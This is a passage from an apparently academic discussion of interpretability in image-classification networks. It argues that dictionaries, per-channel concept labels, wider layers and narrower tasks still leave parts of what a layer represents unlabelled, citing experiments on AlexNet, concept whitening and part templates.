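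The learned dictionaries also leave something out. The two with the clearest directions fail to reconstruct about a tenth of the variance and lose one or two points of accuracy. The JumpReLU version reconstructs nearly all of it, but its directions are no easier to describe than the original units.

Even when accuracy falls only slightly, the remainder may contain features that have little to do with the 1,000 ImageNet classes but would matter for another task. $R^2$ has the opposite weakness, because it counts all variance equally, whether or not later layers use it.

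DUNE's perfect $R^2$ shows that its subunits together lose nothing, but it doesn't show that labels for them would lose nothing, any more than the same score does for the original units. The correlations with single concepts are more relevant, and they are low. Splitting the units raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.34, so one concept accounts for about 12 per cent of a subunit's variance, up from about 1 per cent for an original unit. That still leaves most of the variance unexplained, though some of the shortfall may come from the measurement, since a separate image model estimates how strongly each concept is present, and the list of concepts may lack the right one.

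One could measure what a list of labels leaves out by combining the two tests. This would involve predicting every channel's value from its label alone, running the rest of the network on the predictions, and comparing its accuracy with the original network's.

The arrangement of the directions also carries some information. Ivanov and colleagues describe a three-dimensional layer that represents five features: rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails. The first three directions form a triangle in one plane, which reflects how each beats one and loses to another. The last two point in opposite directions along a separate axis. A dictionary could find all five features and rebuild every activation, but a list of their names would leave out which features belong together and how they are related. Someone would have to examine the angles between the directions to see this.

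### Wide layers and narrow tasks

Someone might reply that these gaps come from having too few channels. A wide enough layer could give each feature its own channel, and a narrow enough task might need only a few features.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of width on AlexNet. They removed its fully connected layers, widened conv5 from 256 to 768 channels, and connected each channel's average value directly to the class predictions. Trained on Places365, this network had many more unique detectors in conv5 than the standard one, and its accuracy was only about half a point lower. A second version, which also had wider earlier layers, was about half a point more accurate than the standard network. But widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 channels, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors.

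Width alone may not explain the first gain. Without the fully connected layers, the network can no longer combine conv5 channels in complicated ways before it predicts a class, so training may have put more recognisable content into single channels. The comparison between 768 and 2,048 channels does not have this problem.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the number of detected concepts may plateau because AlexNet cannot separate any more, or because classifying scenes does not benefit from more. The score could also be a limit, since it counts each concept once and recognises only the 1,197 in Broden. Whatever the cause, if the number of detected concepts stays the same while the number of channels more than doubles, the additional channels either repeat existing labels or match nothing on the list. A larger share of the wider layer's channels then lacks a distinct label.

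Adding channels could give each one a single meaning only if the number of features stopped growing at some point as the network widened. Training would also have to put each feature on its own channel, which it may not do even when there are enough channels. In the toy networks of Lecomte et al., some features still shared a unit by chance when there were 16 times as many units as features. Continuous properties would need either a channel for every distinguishable value or labels that describe a range. Each label would also have to hold for weak activations as well as strong ones.

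A narrow task makes the first of these conditions easier to meet. In the extreme case, a network that only decides whether a skin lesion is malignant outputs a single number with a single meaning, but this is not true of the layers before the output. Chen and colleagues applied concept whitening to a network for this task and aligned two axes with named concepts, a patient's age below 20 and a lesion at least 10 millimetres across. Both axes helped show what the network relied on, but those two facts are not enough to diagnose a lesion, and the remaining axes had no names.

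The part templates provide a more direct test, because Zhang and colleagues used them on both narrow and broader tasks. Restricting each filter to one part lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3.3 points in networks that recognised one kind of animal on Pascal VOC, but raised it in networks that told six kinds apart. This is surprising, because recognising one kind should need fewer features, so the restriction should do less harm. The ordinary one-animal networks were already 95 to 99 per cent accurate, which left little room for improvement. But the drop suggests that even their filters had carried useful information that did not fit into one part per filter.
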